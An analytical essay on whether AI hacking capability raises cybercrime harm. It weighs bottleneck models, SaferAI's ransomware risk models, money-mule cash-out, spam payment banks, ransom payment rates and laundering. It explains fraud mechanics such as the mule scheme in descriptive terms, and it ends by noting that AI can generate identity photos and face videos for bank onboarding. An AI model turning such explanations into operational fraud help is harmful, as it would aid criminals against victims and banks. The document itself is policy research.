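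The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit reporting company, shows how much harm delay can do. In March the company received a warning about a flaw in its web software and began installing the fix, but it missed one old system. Attackers got in on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans. That same year, WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old fix. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, although only about $250,000 reached the attackers' Bitcoin address.

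WannaCry is good evidence that harm does not depend on criminals getting paid. But neither WannaCry nor the Equifax breach shows that ordinary criminals lack skill. American prosecutors blamed the Equifax breach on Chinese military hackers, investigators attributed WannaCry to North Korea, and both attacks used flaws that were already public. The two attacks show how badly companies defend themselves, which the other side accepts, but not why profit-seeking criminals leave so many poorly defended companies alone.

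Defenders can use AI too. Murphy and Stone expect it to help software makers write fixes, review new code and notice suspicious activity, but they doubt that weak companies will benefit soon. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, says software makers met its deadline for fixing 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Delays come later, when companies have to install the fixes, because old systems and understaffed departments slow them down however quickly AI can write the code.

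The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. Its contributors conclude that AI systems can find software flaws and write malicious code, and that criminals and government-linked groups already use them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. But the contributors are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. The report therefore supports the claim that AI supplies useful capability, but leaves open how much harm will follow.

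### Does a test score predict crime?

The main objection to using capability thresholds as a guide to harm is that a test measures only one of the many skills a crime requires. A hacking challenge gives the model a target, a goal and usually a guarantee that a solution exists. The model does not have to choose a victim who can pay, work with unreliable partners or avoid arrest. OpenAI's score on such challenges nearly tripled in three months of 2025, but this does not imply that cybercrime nearly tripled too.

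Rodriguez and colleagues accept part of this. They note that most challenges are simpler than real company networks, and that defenders cannot tell from a high score what to do. They propose measuring how much time, effort and knowledge a model saves an attacker, and whether it can repeat the work against many targets. These measures are closer to what matters, but the scores they published are success rates, which only suggest where such savings might occur. Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI try to connect such results to actual damage through risk models.

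Developers can also reply that a threshold gives early warning. Crime figures arrive late and miss many attacks, so a company that waited for them would add safeguards after the damage. OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, without needing to show that anyone would misuse it. This caution seems reasonable for attacks on power grids or hospitals, since the harm could be very large and the attacker may not care about money.

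The reply is weaker for ordinary profit-seeking crime. A hacking test gives a useful early warning only if hacking ability is among the things that hold attackers back, and the test cannot establish that. Someone would have to show that criminals with better tools attack more victims, or better defended ones, and still collect the money.

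## Whether a gain at one stage raises total harm

Better hacking tools may lead to many more attacks or hardly any more, depending on how the stages of a crime combine. Suppose a ransomware group can get into 40 company networks a month but has the staff to extort only 8 of them. If AI doubles the break-ins to 80, the group might extort 16 companies a month or still only 8.

People who think that capability is not the limit expect 8. In their arithmetic, every stage has a capacity, and the stages cap one another:

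completed crimes = the smallest capacity of any stage

People who think capability is the limit expect something closer to 16. They assume the rate of eight in forty holds however many networks the group enters, so the stages multiply, as in the harm formula (actors × attempts × chance of success × damage).

Under the minimum formula, a gain at one stage can raise total harm when that stage has the smallest capacity. For example, a group with enough break-ins for 40 extortions a month and enough staff for 50 would go from 40 to 50 if its break-ins doubled.

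Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary production. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces their "weak-link" models to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the defective gasket involved in the Challenger space shuttle explosion. In Kremer's theory, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others, so an improvement is worth more when the other steps go well. If everything else in an attack works 80% of the time, raising one step from 50% to 60% increases the chance of success from 40% to 48%. If everything else works 10% of the time, the same improvement increases it from 5% to 6%. Both are one-fifth increases, but the second adds one percentage point instead of eight.

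### SaferAI's nine risk models

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI used the product formula to estimate how much AI adds to the harm from cyberattacks in nine scenarios. In the simplest, an amateur uses phishing emails to redirect a company's invoice payments. In the most demanding, a government unit steals designs from a weapons manufacturer. The others cover data theft, an access broker, denial of service, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity companies.

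*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which modellers first estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. They then ask experts how the factors would change with AI of a given ability, and combine the answers by simulation.

For example, in their model of ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 10 criminal groups carry out these attacks, each making 200 attempts a year. They took the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and kept those whose failure would end the attack. The table gives their best guesses for these steps without AI. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows how many times more attacks would succeed if a step never failed and the other steps stayed the same.

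| Step | Chance of success | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 1.67 times |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 2 times |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 1.43 times |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 1.18 times |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 1.54 times |
| Gathering data | 90% | 1.11 times |
| Controlling the attack from outside | 90% | 1.11 times |
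| Sending the data out | 85% | 1.18 times |
| Encrypting the machines | 80% | 1.25 times |

The nine chances multiply to 6.4%. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the expected harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. Even in a product model, perfecting a single step at most doubles the harm, because no chance can exceed 100%. Perfecting all nine would multiply it by almost 16.

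To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. They asked the experts, for example, how likely a group would be to gain administrator rights with an AI model that could solve hacking tasks up to a certain difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which uses flaws from real software. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons at a workshop, and then answered again.

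Collecting estimates from human experts took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary on the web forum LessWrong. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They tested this method on the small-company scenario, which the human experts had also judged. The model's estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also predicted a much larger rise in total harm than the model did, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

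A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible harms. With the best AI of late 2025, average harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the amateur's phishing. Average harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the averages, so the two falls are poor evidence that AI makes attackers less effective.

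No single factor dominated across the scenarios. The number of attempts per group was never the largest contributor to the change. The simulated experts attributed this to the risk of attracting police attention and a lack of infrastructure, neither of which is a technical skill. The ransomware models also did not show clear target uplift, since AI increased successful attacks on small companies a lot but on large ones only modestly.

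Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and warn against basing decisions directly on the numbers without further validation. SaferAI had not yet compared the models with real incidents when it published its summary. The numbers are more useful for showing which assumptions matter, and the most important ones here are about staff and money.

### How the models treat staff and laundering

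Staff limits do affect the starting estimate of 200 attempts a year. Murray and colleagues imagined a group of ten, with six people attacking and four doing back-office work. They assumed that half of the attempts fail after a day, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days. An attempt therefore takes one person 4.25 days on average, which they rounded up to a five-day working week, so six people could make six attempts a week. They cut this to three, mainly because they doubted that a group of ten could manage six, and arrived at about 150 a year. Two other methods gave 350 and 400, and Murray and colleagues settled on 200.

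After that, the model leaves out the limit, because the experts estimate each factor separately and nothing links the number of successful break-ins to the number of people available to negotiate. At 6.4%, the group succeeds about 13 times a year. If AI doubled the chance of success, ten people could probably handle 26 victims. If AI made every attempt succeed, the formula would give each group 200 victims a year, which is much harder to believe. The product model is therefore less trustworthy for larger gains, including the very large ones that worry people most.

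Murray and colleagues include no separate factor for laundering. They mention that mixing services keep 1% to 3% of the money, and they treat such running costs as too small to limit the number of attacks. They do not estimate the chance that a group fails to turn its ransom into spendable money.

This gap changes the harm estimate only a little. A successful attack costs about $815,000, of which $650,000 is recovery, including lost business. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, assuming 30% of victims pay about $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. If payments stopped, harm would fall by only a fifth, unless groups also gave up, which would reduce the number of actors.

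Some experts said the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate was getting into a programme, since LockBit had asked for a deposit of one Bitcoin. The simulated experts disagreed over whether a lack of skill or a lack of organisation and money kept the number of groups down, and they disagreed more when asked to imagine stronger AI. The estimated number of actors therefore depends on which side of this main dispute about bottlenecks someone takes, though the number alone doesn't reveal it. Someone who thinks skill is scarce will raise the estimate a lot, while someone who thinks trust is scarce will leave it unchanged.

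The tests make this harder to settle. Murray and colleagues had no good test of negotiating, so they asked experts to predict the chance that a victim pays from scores on Cybench, which they say is a poor measure of that skill. The estimates only ranged from 30% to 34%. That may be right, since the experts thought payment depended mostly on the victim's finances and backups, but the estimates are weak evidence about an AI system that is good at negotiating.

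A commenter on the LessWrong summary objected that attacks may multiply once they become profitable, and that returns shrink as attackers use up the easiest targets and defenders spend more. SaferAI agreed that its models, which treat the factors as independent and defences as fixed, leave this out. To link the factors, experts would also have to estimate how they affect each other, and bad estimates could make the model worse.

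### Saving time on part of the work

A third kind of arithmetic applies when the same people do all the work and AI speeds up part of it. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law:

output compared with before = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. The denominator is the time a job now takes as a share of the time it took before.

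Suppose finding a way in takes 30% of a group's time on each job, and AI makes that step ten times faster. The step now takes 3% of the original time and the other work still takes 70%, so each job takes 73% as long and the group can do 1 / 0.73, or about 1.37, times as many. If finding a way in took no time at all, the group could still do only about 1.43 times as many.

In cost estimates from Google's security experts, weaponization and reconnaissance together make up a larger share, 55%. If cost is proportional to working time and AI makes both stages ten times faster, output roughly doubles. An extortionist would gain less because they also have to negotiate and launder the money.

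The formula also assumes that people can switch jobs. If the person who breaks into networks can also negotiate, he puts the time saved on break-ins into negotiation, and output rises. If he cannot, he produces more break-ins that nobody follows up, and the slowest stage again limits output.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that when the steps of a job depend on one another, the gains from AI also depend on how those steps are arranged, so the share of steps AI can do can be misleading. Suppose AI can do five of the ten steps in an attack. If the five come one after another, an agent can run through them while the attacker does something else. If they alternate with steps that need a person, someone has to check and restart the agent each time.

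Hughes and colleagues doubt that even a large jump in automation would remove people from cybercrime. Improvised tools are unreliable, and police, technology companies and rival criminals keep changing the conditions the tools work in. If this is right, the share s would stay below 100%, and the remaining work would set the limit.

### Replacing one resource with another

Real groups can often make up for a shortage. A group short of negotiators can send the same demand to everyone, and one with too few break-ins can buy access. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses it to work out how much a worker's output rises when technology improves but the worker's skills stay the same.

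The same formula can describe a criminal group with two equally important inputs, technical capability C and everything else, E:

output = (½C^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity is 1 / (1 − ρ)

Suppose AI multiplies capability by ten and everything else stays the same. Set both inputs to 1 at the start.

| Elasticity | How easily capability replaces the rest | Output after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
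| 0 | Not at all | 1 |
| 0.5 | With difficulty | 1.8 |
| 1 | Moderately | 3.2 |
| 5 | Easily | 5.1 |

The first row is the minimum model. The harm formula gives a higher result than any row, because ten times as many attempts means ten times the harm even if nothing else increases. Most disagreements about AI and crime are probably about the rows in between.

The elasticity is likely to rise over time. A group can't add negotiators quickly, but over a year it can recruit, change its methods or join a programme that negotiates on its behalf. A study that covers only the first few months after a new tool appears could find no effect even if a large one comes later.

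### More victims to choose from

Extra access can be worth money even when the number of extortions stays at 8, because the group can choose victims likely to pay more. How much it is worth depends on how widely victims differ in what they would pay.

Suppose the group that reaches 40 networks can tell which victims would bring in the most, and victims' values are spread evenly between nothing and $500,000. The best 8 of 40 are the top fifth, worth $400,000 to $500,000 and averaging $450,000. With 80 networks, the best 8 are the top tenth, worth $450,000 to $500,000 and averaging $475,000, so the average take rises by about 6%.

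Ransoms are rarely spread so evenly. In a Pareto distribution, most victims are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. With an exponent of 2, doubling the amount leaves a quarter as many victims worth at least that much. If the poorest victim is worth $50,000, a quarter are worth more than $100,000 and a sixteenth more than $200,000. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The top fifth are worth more than $50,000 × √5, or about $112,000.
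2. With this exponent, the victims above any cut-off are worth twice the cut-off on average, so the best 8 of 40 average about $224,000.
3. The top tenth are worth more than $50,000 × √10, or about $158,000, so the best 8 of 80 average about $316,000.
4. The second average divided by the first is √2, a rise of about 41%.

The second case is probably closer to real ransomware. In one survey that Murray and colleagues used, the average demand on companies with $10 million to $50 million in revenue was $1.7 million, and the median was $330,000. The average was about five times the median, which suggests that a few demands were very large. Under the Pareto distribution above, the average is only 1.4 times the median, so the true gain from choosing could be higher than 41%. However, demands are an imperfect measure of what a victim will pay.

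A group that cannot tell rich victims from poor ones gains nothing from the extra access. If it picked 8 victims at random, it would average $100,000 a victim whether it had access to 40 networks or 80. If it could use AI to identify the 8 most lucrative of the original 40, for instance by reading stolen accounts and insurance papers, the average would rise to $224,000.

The effect on harm is harder to work out than the effect on takings. If richer victims also lose more when their systems stop, harm rises with the average take even if the number of extortions stays the same, which is a case of target uplift. The 72 victims that the group leaves alone may still have to pay for repairs. The group could also sell access to them to a buyer with idle negotiators, who could then extort them. A staff shortage in one group limits extortion overall only if most other groups have the same shortage.

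### When AI widens the bottleneck

AI may also help with the work that was holding the group back. Suppose it drafts the messages and translates the replies, so each extortion takes half as much staff time and the group can handle 16. The table shows the monthly takings, assuming the group always picks the best victims.

| Networks reached | Extortions | Takings, values spread evenly | Takings, Pareto values |
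|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | $3.6 million | $1.8 million |
| 80 | 8 | $3.8 million (up 6%) | $2.5 million (up 41%) |
| 40 | 16 | $6.4 million (up 78%) | $2.5 million (up 41%) |
| 80 | 16 | $7.2 million (up 100%) | $3.6 million (up 100%) |

When victims are worth similar amounts, staff matter far more than access. With the Pareto values, the two matter equally, because total ransom money grows with the square root of networks × extortions. The number of extortions still follows the minimum formula, so a researcher who counted only victims would miss the large effect of better hacking on total ransom money.

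In both columns, doubling access and staff together adds more than the sum of the gains from doubling each alone. A developer who tests a model's hacking and negotiating separately and finds a modest benefit from each would underestimate what a criminal gains by using both.

Relieving one bottleneck helps the group only until another limits it. If the group's launderer can handle 12 payments a month and every victim pays, the group will collect only 12 ransoms even with staff for 16 extortions. But if AI let the group negotiate with 80 victims a month, the 40 break-ins would become the limit, and a better hacking tool that had been nearly useless would become useful.

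SaferAI's models show a small version of this shift within the technical steps. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines, but with the AI of late 2025 it was a smaller one. (The best guesses in the table of steps suggest the opposite order without AI, probably because the experts' range for administrator rights went as low as 25%.) An assessment of which stage limits attackers can therefore go out of date with each new AI model.

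### Evidence that could settle it

Records from individual groups would be the best test. If the stages multiply, a group that gets into 10% more networks should extort about 10% more victims, whatever its size. If each stage limits the others, groups with a backlog of victims they haven't yet extorted should gain nothing, while groups without one should gain nearly the full 10%. If groups select the victims likely to pay most, the number of extortions will stay flat and the average payment will rise.

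Such a test needs to count the networks each group entered, the victims it contacted, the victims who paid, and the amounts they paid. Public lists of victims don't reliably supply any of these figures, but servers seized by police may hold all four. Sudden jumps in access, like the one Cl0p got from the MOVEit flaw, are especially useful for this test. Cl0p's apparent trouble in handling its victims favours the minimum, where the most limited stage sets total harm, although one unusually large haul cannot show what a 10% increase in access would do. Prices of stolen credentials are a rougher clue, since buyers short of access should bid them up.

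Experiments can provide other parts of the calculation. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to identify the bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful uplift. Human uplift studies compare how people do on the same tasks with and without AI, and can measure k, the gain in speed at a technical stage. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one such study, carried out at RAND, an American research organisation. Estimating s, the share of a criminal's time that the stage takes up, requires evidence about how criminals divide their time.

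Forum posts give partial evidence on whether a gain at one stage raises total harm. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides fraud discussions on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages, running from tools and techniques to carrying out the fraud and extracting the money. Talk of AI reached the later stages after delays of 18 and 27 months. About 91% of users appeared in a single stage on a single visit, while 89 people took part in every stage and produced more than tens of thousands of casual users combined.

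The delays fit the view that new capability accumulates at the early stages before it affects how much money criminals extract. They would also fit a product model in which criminals learn slowly. People who are extracting money also have good reasons not to post about it. The concentration among users is more informative. If a trade depends on a few dozen people who can run a fraud from start to finish, giving better tools to thousands of beginners may add little harm, while a tool that doubled what each of the 89 could do might add a lot.

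## Getting paid: mules, banks and cryptocurrency

The last stage of a fraud, extracting the money, may be the hardest. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that thieves already steal far more passwords than they can turn into cash, so passwords are not the bottleneck in thefts from American bank accounts.

### Why a stolen password is worth so little

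Regulation E of the U.S. Federal Reserve limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50, and most banks refund the whole amount. If anyone with a password could send money out of an account in a way that nobody could trace or reverse, a dishonest customer could move her savings to a second account of her own, blame a thief and collect a refund. Banks can therefore afford the guarantee only if they can reverse such transfers or find out who received them.

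Banks seem able to undo many fraudulent transfers. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations, documented by the journalist Brian Krebs, in which thieves tried to take a total of about $5 million and banks blocked or recovered about $4 million. Stealing small sums to avoid notice does not help much. To have an even chance of taking $10,000 in a thousand transfers of $10, a thief would need each transfer to go unnoticed more than 99.9% of the time.

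So the thief recruits a money mule, often through an advert for a work-from-home job as an "account manager" for a foreign firm. A typical theft then runs as follows:

1. The thief uses the stolen password to send $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule's.
2. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a service such as Western Union, which makes the payment final.
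3. The victim reports the theft. The bank refunds her and takes the $9,000 back from the mule's account.

| | Before anyone notices | After the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |

In effect, the thief has stolen from the mule. The victim's money only made the job look genuine and kept funds in the mule's account long enough for the mule to send them on. If the mule cannot repay the $8,100, the bank may never recover it.

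Krebs, who says he interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most received only one transfer, so a gang needs roughly one new mule for every theft. Researchers who took over Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 bank passwords in ten days. At that rate, using every password would take about 303,000 mules a year. Cisco, a network equipment company, estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every mule available. If the true ratio was anywhere near that, stealing twice as many passwords would have added almost nothing to the thieves' income.

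The low asking prices for stolen bank credentials also suggest that getting the money out is the difficult and valuable part of the theft. Sellers on underground markets asked for about 5% of the money in the accounts, or less. In one set of adverts, credentials for accounts worth an estimated $5.3 billion had a total asking price of $163 million, or 3%. Florêncio and Herley reason that nobody who could empty a $5,000 account would sell its password for $250.

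The price evidence is weaker than it looks. These were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published account of a completed sale. Sellers also cheated, so low prices could reflect buyers' distrust of the passwords as much as a shortage of mules. Cisco's ratio was an upper estimate, and the company sells security products. Florêncio and Herley name banks' fraud detection as another possible bottleneck, and they limit their claims to American consumers.

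The argument from refunds is stronger because it rests on what banks can afford rather than on what criminals advertise. But it covers only payments that the customer did not authorise. The guarantee does not apply if a criminal persuades or forces a victim to send the money himself.

### Thirteen banks behind the spam

People who sell counterfeit pills or software by spam have willing customers, but those customers expect to pay by card, so the sellers need a bank that will accept card payments on their behalf.

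In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this business from the email to the bank. They collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam and identified 45 programmes and shop brands selling medicines, copied luxury goods and software. They then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards. Visa's network authorised 76 of them, and the card issuer told the researchers which bank had received each payment. The money went to only 13 banks, three of which handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

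Banks also met the second test of a bottleneck, which is being hard to replace. A spammer who lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar, and hosting that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. Levchenko and colleagues could not find a payment company that would open an account for such a seller in less than five days. These companies also hold back part of a seller's revenue and keep it if there is trouble. The researchers continued placing orders for four months after the study and found many programmes still using the same bank. Most of the others had moved to a bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared.

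The 95% refers to spam volume, not sales value, and a programme that sends a lot of email may sell little. Levchenko and colleagues also assumed that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, and their repeat purchases mostly supported this.

### What happened when the card networks acted

Levchenko and colleagues predicted that cutting off the banks would hurt spammers more than blocking their websites. Visa tightened its rules soon afterwards, in June 2011, which made it possible to test the prediction. Companies whose products were being copied began making undercover purchases to identify the seller's bank, then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank.

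McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 programmes through this campaign. They attempted 676 purchases over two years, 429 of them successfully, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows the result of the next attempted purchase after an account went out of use.

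| Next purchase | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints made sellers change banks but barely raised the number that stopped taking payments altogether. One programme, PharmCash, lost two accounts, opened two more at the same banks, lost those too and then opened two in China. Each round of complaints closed the accounts within about two months. Since McCoy and colleagues bought from each programme about once a month, they could not tell how many days a seller spent without a bank. A forced move could still cost a seller more than $1 million in revenue that the old bank was holding back.

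The averages don't show how much results differed between products. After complaints, 6 of 16 software accounts had no working successor, compared with 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts. One software maker had complained about every programme that sold its products and every new account those programmes opened. Within weeks, a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all the pirate software programmes had closed. Nearly all had, but two survived by dropping that company's products, which left it without grounds to complain.

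The pharmacies had more money and faced less systematic pressure. Some began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, and one affiliate said only about 10% of his orders still went through. Others disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. The share of pharmacy payments with a false category rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental agency.

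Banks were a bottleneck mainly when someone kept pressing them. Occasional complaints from a company raised the sellers' costs, but a company that pursued every new account could shut down a whole line of business.

### Buying help with the cash-out

If cashing out is hard, specialists probably sell it as a service. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) looked for such services on eight dark-web markets that operated between 2011 and 2017, including Silk Road and AlphaBay. They used software to sort listings by the part of a cybercrime business they served, and estimated sales from buyer feedback.

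Cash-out had 12,125 listings and about $7.9 million in revenue, more than any other category. All other categories combined, including malware, exploits, hosting and spam lists, brought in about $600,000, of which malware made up about $58,000. This seems to strongly support the idea that criminals pay most for help with cashing out.

But most of the category was stolen card data. The two best-selling groups of listings were card numbers and "fullz", which are card details sold with the owner's personal information. Florêncio and Herley argue that such data is plentiful and that people who can turn it into cash are scarce. A smaller part of the category offered help with cashing out, such as exchangers who paid out Bitcoin in cash and guides to recruiting mules. The $7.9 million is therefore evidence of a busy trade in goods that still needed cashing out, but it is little evidence of the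 supply of people who could do it.

The trade's small size may be more revealing. The FBI estimated that ransomware alone earned over $1 billion in 2016, while sales of criminal services on these markets came to about $2 million that year. Van Wegberg and colleagues reason that this trade should have grown much faster if newcomers could build such a business entirely from parts they bought. They conclude that criminals still could not easily outsource some important parts. Their data would not include affiliate programmes or private deals between people who know each other, though.

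### What Bitcoin changed

A mule gave a thief a payment that nobody could reverse and a break in the money trail. Bitcoin payments are irreversible without a mule because no bank can cancel a transfer. The recipient can also create an address without proving their identity. Ransom victims send the money themselves, so there is no unauthorised payment for a bank to refund.

Cryptocurrency also removed the limit on the size of each payment. Mules usually handled just under $10,000 at a time, because American banks have to report larger cash transactions. The median ransom in the third quarter of 2026 was $400,000, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). A ransomware gang can collect that sum in one cryptocurrency payment, whereas moving it in transfers of $9,000 would take about 45 mules.

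Bitcoin removed the payment bottleneck only for criminals whose victims were willing to go to the trouble of buying it. Some of the software sellers whom McCoy and colleagues followed tried Bitcoin after losing their banks, and by all accounts it failed. A customer who wants cheap software can go to another shop that takes cards, but a company that cannot open its files has a strong reason to learn how to buy Bitcoin or to hire someone who knows how.

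Cryptocurrency did not hide the payment trail in the Yanluowang case, and the FBI followed it. Criminals who rely on cryptocurrency still have to persuade the victim to pay and then turn the coins into money without losing them or being identified.

### Victims who refuse

Getting victims to pay has become much harder. Coveware, which helps companies respond to ransomware, reported that 23% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025, and 19% where attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. By the second quarter of 2026, the rate for data theft alone had fallen to 15% and the overall rate had reached a new low. Both rose slightly the next quarter, but nearly 80% of cases still ended without a payment.

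Other figures mostly agree. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the share of the security company GuidePoint's clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the average across all clients, including those who paid nothing, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. These figures come from only 18 and 29 negotiations, so a few clients could change them a lot.

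The exception is a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), in which 48% of victims with encrypted data paid, about the same as in earlier years. That figure covers only the 56% of attacks that reached encryption. Multiplying the two percentages gives 27% of all attacks, which is much closer to the other estimates. The 27% leaves out victims whose data was only stolen, some of whom will have paid.

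More attacks are not making up for victims' refusals to pay. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites figures from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company. Ransom payments fell 8% in 2025, to roughly $820 million, while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by about 50%. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by nearly 40%.

The number of publicly named victims can rise without more attacks, because gangs mostly name victims who have not paid. If the share who pay fell from 40% to 28%, for example, the share who refuse would rise from 60% to 72%, and the list of named victims would grow by a fifth with the same number of attacks. More refusals could account for part of the 50% rise, though probably not all of it.

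Cl0p's campaigns come closer to a direct test of what extra access is worth. The gang repeatedly bought or found a previously unknown flaw in widely used business software, copied data from every customer it could reach and demanded money from each. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid, largely from the company's own cases. The last column is the product of the two before it and does not come from Coveware.

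| Software attacked | Year | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Number who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

MOVEit gave Cl0p about twenty times as many victims as GoAnywhere had a few months earlier, but only two or three times as many paid. The number who paid would have risen about twentyfold if it had grown in proportion to the number of victims, and not at all if something after the break-in had set a fixed limit. The actual increase was much closer to what a fixed limit would produce.

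Lyne and MacColl suggest that Cl0p's staff may have been unable to deal with so many victims at once. Coveware gives more weight to the fact that many victims could work out for themselves what the gang had taken. But in 2025 Cl0p stole sensitive data through Oracle's business software and got one of its weakest responses, even though most victims could not tell what was missing. The number of payers also doesn't show how much each one paid, and a campaign that reaches thousands of organisations will reach more rich ones.

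The Accellion exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks the campaign that used it earned tens of millions. An AI model that found the flaw for free would have added perhaps 1% to the profit. It could make a larger difference to gangs that cannot raise a few hundred thousand dollars, but they would still have to extort money from the same victims.

### Why victims stopped believing

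Victims who pay for a decryption key can test it, but those who pay to have stolen data deleted cannot check that it has been. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) attributes much of the fall in payments to this difference. Many advisers had trusted LockBit to delete data after a payment because its income depended on its reputation, but the 2024 police operation proved them wrong. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole customer records through the software company Klue. Someone apparently paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples.

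Leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group, which steals files from law firms, revealed the names of several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Coveware expects some gangs to go back to encryption, where payment buys something the victim can use.

Refusing to pay ransoms has not protected victims from damage. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, up 11% from a year earlier. If gangs respond to refusals by encrypting more systems to force payment, each attack could become more harmful, at least until the gangs give up.

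A few victims still pay a great deal. In the second quarter of 2026, the average payment was about $1.9 million, far above the median of $150,000, because several law firms paid large sums to the Silent Ransom Group. An attacker who picks victims with embarrassing files can therefore profit even if most victims refuse to pay.

### Laundering and sanctions

Hiding the source of a ransom after it arrives appears to cost little. In SaferAI's ransomware model, cryptocurrency mixers charged far less than the mule's 10% cut, but their fee doesn't account for the risk that police seize the money.

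Launderers also sell their services through guarantee marketplaces, which hold a customer's deposit until the launderer has delivered. The best known, Huione Guarantee, ran on the messaging service Telegram and belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian company. In 2025 FinCEN, the U.S. Treasury's financial crime unit, found that the group had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including money from online scams and North Korean thefts. That averages more than $1 billion a year, compared with about $820 million in ransoms paid to all ransomware gangs in 2025. Laundering capacity does not look like the main limit on ransomware, even if most of Huione's customers were scammers.

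Telegram closed the marketplace's channels in May 2025, and traders moved to similar markets. Sanctions on exchanges have had similar results. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange that ransomware groups used, in April 2022, but it kept trading for almost three years. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers. Tether, which issues a digital coin worth one dollar, also froze coins that Garantex held. By August the Treasury had sanctioned a successor, Grinex.

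As when the pharmacies changed banks, one measure raises costs, but the business reappears unless someone keeps going after it. Bitcoin has no equivalent of Visa that could shut out every launderer at once. Coins such as Tether's have an issuer that can freeze them, so criminals who prefer a stable dollar value again face some of the control they had escaped.

Sanctions also affect whether victims can pay. After the Treasury sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019, Americans who paid it risked breaking the law. Security researchers then saw its members switch ransomware brands, which made it harder for victims to know whom they were paying. The sanctions hindered the group but did not stop its attacks.

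### Could AI make it easier to get paid?

AI seems most likely to help criminals who need bank accounts. When Florêncio and Herley wrote, American banks generally required a new customer to come to a branch with identity documents and stand in front of a camera. Many banks and payment apps now accept a photograph of a document and a short video of a face, and AI can generate both.

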